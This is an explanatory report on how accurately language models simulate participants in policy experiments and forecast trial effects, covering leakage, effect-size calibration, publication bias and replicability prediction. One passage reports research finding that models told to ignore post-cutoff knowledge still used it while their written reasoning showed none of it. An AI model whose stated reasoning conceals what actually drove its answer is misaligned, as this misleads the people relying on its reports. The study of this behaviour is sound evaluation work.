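Simulation A is 10 points too low in both conditions, so the errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, and the estimated effect is exactly right. Simulation B is much closer to the real averages, but its estimated effect is more than twice the real one. In general, the error in the effect equals the error with the message minus the error without it. A survey of people who have not seen the message can reveal only the error without it.

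This can mislead anyone who tries to improve a simulation by adjusting the prompt. Li and Ji compared candidate prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as someone evaluating an untested policy would have to do. One prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental condition. It produced the most realistic answers with all three models, but made the predicted effects less accurate in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the tree outcome, the error of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku rose from 8 points to 44.

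The examples may have caused part of this. The prompts for treated people included example answers from different people than the prompts for untreated people did, so chance differences between the two sets of examples could change the predicted effect.

Another prompt had the model work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting their answer. This made the predicted effects more accurate in 8 of the 9 combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5 and 6 points. But the answers were not consistently more realistic, so someone testing only for realism would have had no clear reason to choose this prompt.

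Realism was no better a guide to which countries' simulations could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, three of the ten countries with the most realistic answers were also among the ten with the most accurate effects. Li and Ji analyzed two more experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, and again found no consistent relationship between realism and accuracy.

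The three models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All are small and inexpensive, and by 2026 they were far behind the best available, so larger models might make much smaller errors. But the arithmetic of the invented example applies to any model, so accurately predicting untreated people's answers doesn't show that a model will predict the change correctly.

### Attitudes and behavior

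The models were least accurate on trees. Their answers differed from those of real people by roughly 15 to 18 points on belief and policy support, but by more than 40 on trees. Their errors in predicting treatment effects were also largest for trees.

Real people's attitudes predict their behavior poorly, but the people GPT-4o-mini simulated acted on their opinions far more consistently. In the human data, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with the number of trees a person earned. In the simulated data the correlation was 0.39, even though the model predicted the two outcomes in separate sessions.

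The same problem affected the comparison of interventions. Among real people, interventions that changed beliefs more did not tend to produce more trees (a correlation of −0.03). In the simulation that began with values and beliefs, the correlation was 0.82. Someone using that simulation to look for interventions that get people to act would mostly have found ones that change their beliefs. Its prompt also had the lowest overall error on effects, so a lower average error didn't mean that the simulated people connected opinions and actions as real people do.

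Li and Ji then edited the texts of three interventions to see whether the predictions changed sensibly. When they reversed the argument of the text about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of its effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as one would expect. The changes in the estimate for trees made less sense, since removing the text's persuasive force raised it by 3.5 points while reversing the argument lowered it by 1.3.

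It also did not reliably help to tell the model that behavior changes less than attitudes do. This instruction reduced the error on trees by 2 points for the scientific-consensus text. It increased the error by 8 points for an intervention in which people wrote a letter as their future selves, because the model already underestimated that effect. A general warning about the gap between attitudes and behavior doesn't indicate which interventions get people to act.

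The gap matters for most of what a county does. A simulation might show that residents find one letter about a benefit clearer and more convincing than another. But the county needs to know how many more families will apply, which also depends on whether they open the letter, find their documents and get through the form.

### Tests with a newer model

Shao and colleagues used a much more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, to simulate two experiments in which participants learned how many other people care about climate change. In the larger one, with 4,003 Americans, the treatment was a statement that 79% of Americans think people in the United States should try to fight global warming. The other covered 3,361 people in 11 countries who already believed in climate change. Each simulated person had the profile and earlier survey answers of a real participant, and answered both with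 and without the information.

| Outcome | Effect on real people (SD) | Effect in the simulation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to speak up about climate change, US | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Intention to discuss climate change, 11 countries | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Beliefs about what other Americans do and think, US | 0.351 | 0.065 |

Sonnet 5.5 predicted the effect on intentions very closely. But the information had almost no effect on real people's intentions, so a forecast of zero would also have been close. The information had a large effect on real people's beliefs about other Americans, and the simulated effect was less than a fifth of that size. Shao and colleagues singled out the beliefs outcome after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had registered.

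The simulation did correctly predict that people who had most underestimated other Americans' concern would change their beliefs the most, and the strength of this pattern was close to that among real participants. A model can therefore predict who will respond more even when its prediction of the average response is badly wrong.

Leakage may be a concern, since Sonnet 5.5 recognized the American experiment in all 20 attempts. But it never reproduced the published figure for public concern when asked without a profile, and any memory of the results evidently did not help it predict beliefs.

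These results also show the limits of rescaling. GPT-4's predicted effects had to be multiplied by 0.56, but the same correction would reduce Sonnet 5.5's estimate for beliefs from 0.065 to 0.036, moving it further from the real 0.351. A multiplier is less reliable the more the new forecast differs from the ones used to calculate it, including in the model, the prompt and the kind of outcome.

In another test, Shao and colleagues simulated five-person groups that had to pool 30 facts, each known to only some members, to find the best option. Groups of real people mentioned 2.9 more facts when they had an AI facilitator. In the simulations, the increase was 1.0 with Sonnet 5.5 and 1.4 with the open-weight model Qwen, but the number fell by 1.8 with Mistral, which is also open-weight.

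Sonnet 5.5's simulated groups mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts without help. A facilitator could add at most 2.8 more, so none could have matched the effect on real people. A simulation of a county program could fail in the same way. If simulated parents read every notice and meet every deadline, the model will predict that reminders have no effect.

### Training on past experiments

These studies used general-purpose models, which their developers had not trained specifically to imitate participants. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tried that kind of training in their 2025 paper *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

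On experiments left out of its training data, the fine-tuned model matched the distribution of human answers better than the original model did, by 26% in one version of the paper and 36% in another. It also did 13% better than GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model. The improvement rose to 71% when the training data included some conditions of an experiment and the test used the others. Training on some conditions to predict others would suit a county that has tried three letters on residents and wants to predict the response to a fourth.

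All of these figures measure how closely simulated answers match human ones. They don't directly measure errors in treatment effects, and Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that those errors shrink as the match improves. Li and Ji did no fine-tuning but suggest it for future work. Training on people who received different treatments could help, because the data show how answers change with treatment. To establish that, researchers would have to score the fine-tuned model on the difference between conditions.

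### Correcting a simulation with real answers

If the county can survey some real residents, it can measure the simulation's error and subtract it. Li and Ji recommend this where suitable data exist, and mention a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, the calculation for each condition is:

corrected average = average simulated answer + average gap between real and simulated answers

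The researcher averages the simulated answers from many profiles, then measures the gap between real and simulated answers in a smaller group of real people, each paired with a simulation of the same person. In the cash program example, the simulated averages were 61 without the cost and 55 with it. Suppose the county also surveys 400 real residents and shows the cost to a random half. Those who don't see it answer 1 point lower on average than their simulated counterparts, and those who do see it answer 3 points higher. The corrected averages are 60 and 58, so the estimated effect shrinks from −6 points to −2.

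This correction comes from the same question, population and model, unlike a fixed multiplier. It also removes the simulation's bias on average, however bad the simulation is. But the estimate again has sampling error, which depends mainly on the number of real people.

How much the simulation adds depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. With a very large number of simulated answers and the best weighting, n real answers give about as much precision as n ÷ (1 − r²) would without the simulation, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. The 200 real residents in each condition would provide as much precision as 267 if r is 0.5, or 220 if r is 0.3. The county would save some money on its survey but would still need to question real residents.

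A survey like this is cheap for a message or a letter, but the real answers about a program that pays people for three years come from people who have received the money. The county would therefore have to run a pilot before it could correct the simulation.

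## Forecasting trials from their registered plans

A direct forecast needs only a description of the study, without simulated residents or a pilot. In an early comparison of direct forecasting and simulation, *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2024) gave GPT-4 the set-ups of 15 field experiments from marketing and information systems. GPT-4 picked the right conclusion about 66% of the time when it judged the experiment as an observer and 47.9% of the time when it played the participants.

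Fifteen experiments are too few to show which method is better, but researchers have since tested direct forecasts on many more. In Vivalt's test, the strictest of these, models predict the size of each effect, and their predictions are compared with results that came out after their training. In the earlier tests, models mostly predicted the direction of effects in published studies, and their high scores are hard to interpret.

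### Picking the direction in published studies

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, expanded their test to 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. Anthropic's Claude extracted the set-up and conclusions from each paper, for a total of 1,261 conclusions. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote a reversed version and a version with no relationship. For example, one set of options was that housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it, or are unrelated to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the set-up and chose the true conclusion 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

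Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, so the options contained no effect sizes. Without an effect size, a county can learn that job training raises earnings but not whether the gain is worth the cost.

GPT-4o's training data probably also included descriptions of many of these experiments. To check whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues looked separately at papers from 2024, since the training data ended in October 2023. Accuracy was higher for 2024 than for any other year, which they took as a sign that memorization was not a major concern. But economists often circulate a paper for years before a journal publishes it, so some of the 2024 results may well have been online before October 2023.

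Comparing scores before and after a cutoff is a poor test for leakage, even when the dates are right. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after their training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized them. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which researchers usually interpret as leakage. The likely reason is that a model's information is most complete for the period just before its cutoff and gradually goes out of date. The test can also miss leakage, because a model that has memorized old results can score equally well on new ones if those are easier.

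GPT-4o's mistakes were also very consistent. Chen and colleagues asked each question 20 times and reported nearly perfect accuracy on 71% of conclusions and almost zero on 18%. A commissioner who got a wrong answer and repeated the question to check it would usually have received the same answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is thin. None of these topics was significantly related to accuracy except in combination with whether the conclusion was positive or negative. For example, some models did better on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones. For the most accurate set-up, in which GPT-4o reasoned before answering, the two factors together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy.

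In *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions*, Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on experiments that tried to change what people eat or throw away. They drew the data from 74 published articles and held out some of the results. The model predicted the direction of 79% of the held-out effects, but it may have seen the articles in its original training, and it scored lower on unpublished results.

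Kaiser and colleagues then tried the model on 12 unpublished experiments. It got the direction right in 6.6 of them on average, or 55%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. Twelve experiments are too few to distinguish 55% from 50%. It is also unclear why accuracy fell, because two of the new experiments used financial incentives, which were rare in the training data.

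### From 14,103 questions to 1,459

Vivalt began with the plans that economists had registered for their studies. These plans yielded 14,103 questions, according to the November 2026 revision of the paper, whose figures replace those in the October abstract. Vivalt matched 5,307 of the questions to reported results and kept 1,459, from 36 papers. The final test used about one question in ten, and this selection could have made the models look better or worse than they are.

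Drawing the questions from a trial's plan keeps the results from influencing which questions are asked, because the plan lists the outcomes before anyone knows which ones will change. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that people who write forecasting questions after the event tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. For example, a company's revenue in late 2025 would have been a reasonable thing to ask about in 2024, but if the company has since collapsed, nobody looking through 2025 news is likely to write that question. Similarly, someone who has read a trial's results would mostly ask about the outcomes that changed, and a model could score well by always predicting a change.

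Vivalt chose studies with good documentation, and 33 of the 36 papers came from the American Economic Association's trial registry. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions, although the pattern varied between models and types of record. A county that gives a model only one paragraph about a proposed program may therefore get a less accurate forecast than these results suggest.

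Matching questions to results removed 62% of the questions, and much of this loss is normal in economics. In *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines, and Publication Patterns in Economics*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2025) traced 230 studies from the same registry, eight or nine years after registration. For the average study, 58% of the registered hypotheses had no available result. Even among studies that had produced a paper, results were missing for 49% of the hypotheses.

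This matters for the score if researchers are less likely to report small effects. Suppose a model predicts 0.10 SD for an outcome that doesn't change, and the researchers leave that outcome out of their paper. A forecast of zero would have been right, but the comparison omits that outcome, so the model looks better against the zero rule than it should. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found signs of such selection. Among the hypotheses with available results, 52% showed no significant effect in papers from the top five journals, 64% in other published papers and 70% in unpublished ones, though chance could explain these differences. The problem may be smaller in Vivalt's sample, because all but three of the 36 papers are working papers or reports, which journals have not yet selected.

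Vivalt also dropped results that did not match the original question closely enough or could not be converted into SD units. Some imperfect matches may remain, which would make the models look less accurate because a correct prediction of one outcome would be scored against a slightly different one. The other main reason for excluding results was that they had been disclosed early.

The 36 remaining papers cover varied subjects, including a ban on buying sugary drinks with food stamps, rewards for using less electricity at peak times, AI tutoring, and public support for breaking up big firms. With so few papers, one or two can noticeably change the results.

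### How large the errors were

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a training cutoff of April 30, 2026, so Vivalt tested it only on papers whose results first appeared in May or later. This left 862 questions from 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result.

For working hours in the $1,000-a-month cash trial, the median error of 0.053 SD is about 1.05 hours a week. Recipients worked 1.29 hours less, so a forecast with that error would have predicted a drop of either 0.24 or 2.34 hours. A commissioner might draw very different conclusions from those two numbers. The error is small compared with how much people's hours differ, but not compared with the effects of many policies.

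Astra also made some much larger errors. Its average error was 0.098 SD, almost twice the median, and its mean squared error was 0.021, a root mean squared error of about 0.15 SD. When Vivalt left out one paper at a time, the mean squared error ranged from 0.018 to 0.022. The lower figure implies that a single paper accounted for about a fifth of the total squared error.

The table shows how all six models did on these 862 questions, alongside the two simple rules of predicting the average effect in the other papers and always predicting zero.

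| Forecaster | Mean squared error, papers weighted equally | Mean squared error, questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.0180 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.0177 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.0176 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.0166 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.0244 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.0254 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.0255 |

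When each paper counted equally, Astra's error was about 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero, and about 40% lower than the error from predicting the other papers' average. When each question counted equally, Astra's error was only 36% lower than with either rule.

The weighting matters because two papers supplied 594 of the 862 questions. A study of news subscriptions during Brazil's 2022 election supplied 319, and a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions supplied 275. If every question counts equally, these two papers determine more than two-thirds of the score. If every paper counts equally, the four papers with only one question together determine almost a fifth of the score, and each of their questions counts 319 times as much as one about Brazilian news. Weighting papers equally is more relevant to a county considering a new policy, because predicting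 that policy's effects is more like predicting the results of a new study than another outcome in an old one.

The weighting matters even more for GPT-5.1, the weakest model. Its error was 25% lower than the zero rule's with papers weighted equally, but only 4% lower with questions weighted equally. In the sample of papers from February onward, with questions weighted equally, its error was almost the same as that of the average of the other papers (0.0318 against 0.0320).

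A few papers with very large effects can also make the models' advantage look bigger. On all 36 papers, GPT-5.5's error was 62% lower than the error from always predicting zero. Without the four papers that count only in the sample starting in January, it was 39% lower. GPT-5.5's error hardly changed, but the zero rule's fell from 0.086 to 0.054. This implies that the four papers had effects of around 0.6 SD, which is enormous for a social policy, and that GPT-5.5 predicted them fairly well. It therefore did not get its low error just by predicting small effects for everything. One of the four papers, whose title describes the learning gains as "massive", is a trial of supervised practice with Khan Academy, an online learning platform, in Indian schools.

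Part of each forecast's error is sampling error in the trial. Vivalt could subtract the sampling error for 19 of the papers from May onward, which left Astra with a mean squared error of 0.015, or a typical error of about 0.12 SD in predicting the true effect. Astra's mean squared error on these papers was about 50% lower than the zero rule's before the subtraction and about 60% lower after it, because the same amount of sampling error was removed from both.

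Vivalt also tried prompting the models to start from similar past studies or to consider several scenarios, but neither prompt consistently improved accuracy. Giving the models less room to reason increased the errors of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by about 9% on the papers from May onward but made little difference to the others.

### Whether the sizes and intervals can be taken at face value

Vivalt tested whether the models exaggerated by fitting a line through the results plotted against the forecasts. A slope of 1 means that when one forecast is 0.10 SD higher than another, the result is also 0.10 SD higher on average. Ana, the invented forecaster who doubled every effect, would have a slope of 0.5. The models exaggerated only slightly, with slopes between 0.86 and 0.90.

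GPT-4's simulations, by contrast, had to be multiplied by about 0.56, and human experts' forecasts for the nudge-unit trials were three times too high. By the formula for the gain over always forecasting zero, forecasts that need a multiplier of 0.88 already achieve about 98% of the gain possible with rescaling, so shrinking them would barely help. The method may be part of the reason they need so little shrinking, since a model that reads a plan can take into account that most policies have small effects. But Vivalt's models were also much newer than GPT-4 and forecast different studies.

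The models' 80% intervals were also fairly reliable. For five of the six models, they contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of results. GPT-5.1's intervals contained only 65.3%, and it was the only model for which Vivalt could statistically reject good calibration.

With so few papers, however, a moderately overconfident model could easily pass this test. Results from the same paper tend to be similar, so 862 questions provide much less evidence than 862 separate studies would. If all the results in each paper fell inside or outside the ranges together, the standard error for 21 papers would be about 9 percentage points. The actual standard error is smaller, but a model whose ranges truly contain 72% of results might still look well calibrated.

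Models did much worse on another test of intervals. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search a collection of older articles. The best model's intervals (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) contained 79.1% of the answers, and the worst model's contained 61.5%.

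The kind of question may explain part of the difference. Nearly all treatment effects in SD units fall within a narrow range around zero, whereas news quantities can be anywhere from a fraction to many millions. In *QuantSightBench*, most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The model matters too, because GPT-5.1 was tested on both kinds of question and fell about 15 points short of the stated level each time. A county's request for a range for the number of families who will apply to a program is more like the news questions, so the county should not assume that Vivalt's calibration results apply.

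The width of a model's interval also gives some warning of how reliable the forecast is. When Vivalt sorted the forecasts into five groups by width, the groups with wider intervals generally had larger errors, and Qin and Andriushchenko found the same pattern for news questions. But a wide interval may just mean that the trial is small and its result will be noisy. Registered plans often state how many people will take part, so a model could widen its interval only because the trial is small, even if its uncertainty about the policy's true effect is no greater.

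### Whether the models could have seen the results

Vivalt checked for early disclosures in seminar and conference abstracts, companion papers, researchers' websites and CVs, and media reports, and excluded papers even when the evidence of disclosure was weak. For example, Vivalt dropped a study of risk scores in child-protection cases because one of its authors had publicly described a finding, even though the author did not name the experiment and may have meant another study. But nobody can search every talk, private website or deleted page that could have ended up in a model's training data.

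Vivalt therefore also asked the models to report any results they recalled. The models reported none for the 39 papers that had passed the search (three of these later dropped out because they had no usable questions). They did report results for some papers that Vivalt had excluded for early disclosure, so the check can detect at least some leaks.

A model may still use knowledge that it doesn't report. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from a forecasting tournament and told them to use only information from before 2023. The models did better on questions settled before their training ended than on questions settled afterward, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. When the models wrote out their reasoning, more than 98% of it contained no information from 2023 or later, yet they still did better on the questions whose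 answers they could have seen. An explanation that mentions no leaked results is therefore weak evidence that the forecast didn't use them. Disclosing such knowledge, as Vivalt asked models to do, may be easier than ignoring it.

Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had predicted best, on the theory that a model would be unusually accurate about results it had seen. Even with up to half of the papers removed, every model still beat the average of the other papers, so a few memorized papers are unlikely to have produced the whole advantage.

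Partial leakage would be harder to catch. Zhang and Stadie model it as a pull from the honest forecast toward the true answer:

share of the squared error that leakage removes = w × (2 − w)

Here w is the fraction of the distance to the answer that the forecast moves. Moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%. Suppose a trial's result is 0.40 SD and a model would have predicted zero without any hint of the result, for a squared error of 0.16. If the model has seen a vague remark that the program worked well and predicts 0.20 instead, the error falls to 0.04. That is still about twice Astra's average, so this paper would not be among the best predicted, and the check would probably not exclude it.

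Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing a model with a similar one that can't have seen the results. Vivalt's figures allow a rough version of this. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, eight months before Astra's cutoff, but its error on the papers from May onward was only about 6% higher than Astra's. If disclosures during those eight months had helped Astra a lot, the gap should have been wider. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, also predicted the four papers with very large effects fairly well, with a mean squared error of about 0.04, calculated the same way as for GPT-5.5. These comparisons can't rule out leaks from before the older models' cutoffs, and differences in ability could hide a small leak.

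Some plans also gave clues to the results. Several described a pilot, and the nursing home plan gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded. Using a pilot is legitimate, since a county might have one too, but it makes the main result easier to predict. Vivalt repeated the analysis without papers whose plans contained pilot findings, made-up example results, or main-study statistics that had to be removed first. This left 16 papers and 235 questions for the period from May onward. Astra's error rose to 0.025 and the zero rule's to 0.049, so Astra's advantage was about the same as before.

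Researchers also sometimes revise their plans late. The analysis plan for a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, is dated May 13, 2026, two years after the trial was registered, and it included figures on how much students had used the tutor. Vivalt removed the tables with these figures before writing the questions. But if researchers have seen some results before they revise a plan, those results could influence which outcomes they choose, and Vivalt acknowledges that the checks can't fully rule this out.

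### What the forecasts still have to beat

No human experts forecast the same questions, so we can't tell from Vivalt's results whether Astra would do better than a panel of economists who had read the same plans. People greatly overestimated effects in several other sets of trials, but they might have done better on these.

Vivalt roughly compares the AI's forecasts with what a careful analyst might do without AI, which is to average the earlier studies of the same policy. Vivalt used older studies collected for a 2020 paper, covering 47 combinations of a policy and an outcome with at least three studies each, and predicted each study's effect from the others in its combination. The mean squared error was 0.095, but effects in the older studies were larger. Scaled down to match the papers from May onward, the error was 0.035, about the same as when the average of all other papers was used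 as the prediction.

Astra's error of 0.021 is 40% lower, but with so few papers, a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Astra's cutoff excludes it from the larger sample, which starts in February. On that sample, the four newer models beat the scaled average by a statistically significant margin, while GPT-5.1 did not. The models and the averages were predicting different studies, and the scaling only partly corrects for that.

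An analyst could also improve on a simple average by accounting for differences between the studies, such as where they took place or whom they covered. Vivalt estimates that to match Astra, the analyst would have to explain at least 40% of the variation in true effects between studies of the same policy. In the older collection, the most useful single characteristic typically explained about 10%.

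## When published findings fail to replicate

Many published findings fail to replicate, meaning that a test of the same claim with new data does not support it. If AI policy advice is checked against a published result that is wrong, an accurate forecast will look inaccurate. A language model whose training data contain many wrong results may also make wrong forecasts, as may an analyst who averages earlier studies that were wrong.

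Errors in a published trial and in a model's prediction can also cancel out. Suppose a county that adopts a program will get its true effect of 0.10 SD, but the published trial reports 0.25 SD. A model that has learned to predict exaggerated effects predicts 0.25 and gets a perfect score, while a model that correctly predicts 0.10 scores worse.

### Replicating 274 claims

The US defense research agency DARPA funded the SCORE program (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to learn how often findings replicate and whether people or machines can predict which ones will. As part of SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields such as economics, education and psychology. Every claim was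 a positive result, usually a statistically significant one.

A replication counted as a success if its result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated. For another 40%, the replication found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) standard deviations (SD), so the drop is like going from 0.52 SD to 0.20 SD.

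The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest came from pooling the original and new data, which lets an exaggerated original result count as evidence for itself. The lowest was the share of papers whose original effect fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. That rate matters most to a commissioner who budgets around the published size of an effect.

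A failed replication doesn't prove that the effect is zero. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But if the true effect was only 0.4 times the published one (the ratio of the two medians), its chance of detecting the effect was about 45%. So even if every finding had been real but exaggerated to that degree, about half would have failed to replicate. But almost none would have reversed direction, so exaggeration alone can't explain the 10% that did.

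### How selection inflates effects

Suppose 100 counties each test the same mentoring program on 400 people, half of them in the comparison group. The true effect is 0.10 SD everywhere, and each trial has a standard error of 0.10 SD. To be statistically significant, a result has to be about twice the standard error, or 0.196 SD. About 17 of the 100 trials will find a benefit that large by luck, and their average will be about 0.25 SD. If journals publish only those 17, readers will see a program that worked in every published trial, with an average effect two and a half times its true size, even if no one cheated.

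Reading more of the published trials doesn't correct the overestimate. A standard method of combining the 17 results gives an effect of 0.25 SD with a standard error of 0.024, which seems to rule out the true value of 0.10. Averaging the trials preserves the bias they share, just as averaging forecasts preserves an error that all the experts share.

Selective publication also distorts forecast scores. The table shows the expected mean squared error of two invented forecasters who each give one number for every trial.

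| Forecast | Scored on the 17 published trials | Scored on all 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD (the true effect) | 0.024 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 SD (the published average) | 0.002 | 0.033 |

On the published trials, the forecaster who knows the truth has twelve times the error of the one who exaggerates. Vivalt's correction for sampling error would subtract the squared standard error, 0.010, which would still leave the accurate forecaster with an error of 0.014. The correction assumes that chance errors average zero, but they don't among trials selected for large effects.

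A milder version of the problem remains even if every trial is published. Someone who looks through many trials for the largest effect will tend to pick one in which chance helped, so a repeat will usually find less. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If true effects and sampling errors both follow bell curves, the best guess is:

expected true effect = average effect + reliability × (reported effect − average effect)

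Reliability is the share of the variation in reported effects that comes from real differences between policies. Suppose policies have an average effect of 0.05 SD, and that the standard deviation of their true effects and the standard error of each trial are both 0.10. Reliability is then 0.5, and if a trial reports an effect of 0.25 SD, the best guess for the true effect is 0.15. With four times as many participants, reliability rises to 0.8 and the best guess to 0.21. Sims, Anders and colleagues warn that trials too small to detect an effect reliably tend to exaggerate it when they do find one (*Quantifying "promising trials bias" in randomized controlled trials in education*, 2023). Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from which trials people pay attention to.

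SCORE replicated only positive claims, so some decline was inevitable. But this choice excluded few results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of all claims in a sample of 200 papers were already significant. Most of the selection therefore probably happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to accept.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) shows how large publication bias can be, because it included all the nudge-unit trials, whether or not a journal had published them. The nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points in the main analysis, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference, or roughly 5 points. Differences between the nudges explained most of the rest.

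### How much of this applies to registered trials

SCORE's papers include laboratory experiments and analyses of existing data as well as trials, and journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, so its 49% is not the failure rate of policy trials. The replication rate was 42.5% in economics and 63% in education, but these rates come from only 24 and 13 papers, so the gap could easily be chance.

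Null results are also far more common in registered trials. More than half of the results that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues traced for registered economics hypotheses were not significant, compared with about 10% of claims in SCORE's sample. The two projects counted different things, since one started from plans and the other from finished papers, but the size of the gap suggests that results from registered studies are much less selected.

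Registration by itself may not be the reason. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registered trials showed about as many signs as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. According to the published version of the paper, many registrations have no such plan or are too vague to constrain the researchers.

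This matters for Vivalt's test of direct forecasts, because only 16 of its 36 papers had a public analysis plan in the main economics registry. Another 17 were registered without a public plan, though Vivalt favored the more detailed registrations. Most of the 36 were working papers that no journal had yet selected, so their results are probably a much better benchmark than those of journal articles, but they may still be somewhat exaggerated.

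The models in Vivalt's test overestimated effects only slightly. A model that repeated the effect sizes in journals would probably have overestimated by much more. Recent models seem to have learned to discount published effect sizes, at least when someone gives them a detailed plan and asks for a number.

Randomized policy trials sometimes fail to replicate. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews research on social programs, notes that many positive initial findings in social policy do not hold up in later rigorous evaluations. It highlights one exception, Per Scholas, a job training program that again produced large earnings gains for low-wage workers.

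### Whether AI can spot the weak findings

If AI could tell which findings will replicate, it could correct for much of this. Adam Russell, who proposed SCORE while at DARPA, told The New York Times (2026) that he wanted something like a credit score for research, so that people could say "we can premise a policy on it".

Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues built three of SCORE's AI systems and trained them to predict experts' judgments (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026). The systems' scores somewhat resembled the experts' scores but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

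The Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, then opened the task to anyone through its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received details of each paper, the claim, and key statistics such as the effect size and p-value, and had to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. They could train their systems on hundreds of earlier replications and use any automated method, so the contest didn't test only language models.

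The organizers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty measures how hard the task is, and it is highest when half the claims replicate. Calibration error is the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual replication rates. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't.

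| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the highest-rated fifth | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the lowest-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |

The first round was a clear failure. Every team did better than random numbers but worse than predicting 50% for every claim. About half the claims replicated, regardless of how confident the systems were.

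For the second round, the teams could also train on the outcomes of the first, which came from the same SCORE project. Discrimination and calibration both improved. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the preprint on these two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The AUC is the chance that a system scores a replicable claim above a non-replicable one, so guessing would give 0.5. But the systems still gave too high a probability to many claims that failed to replicate.

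The third round used claims about health behavior from a different replication project. The systems still discriminated fairly well, but their calibration got worse. The Center for Open Science suggests that predictions may have been anchored to the replication rates of the earlier rounds, which were too high for this one. Giving every claim in the third round a 55% chance of replicating would have scored about 0.256, compared with about 0.248 for using the actual rate of 46%. That difference is enough to push a system with a small advantage above 0.25, but it is too small to explain the worst scores. The claims with the most confident predictions replicated much less often than predicted, which also points to overconfidence.

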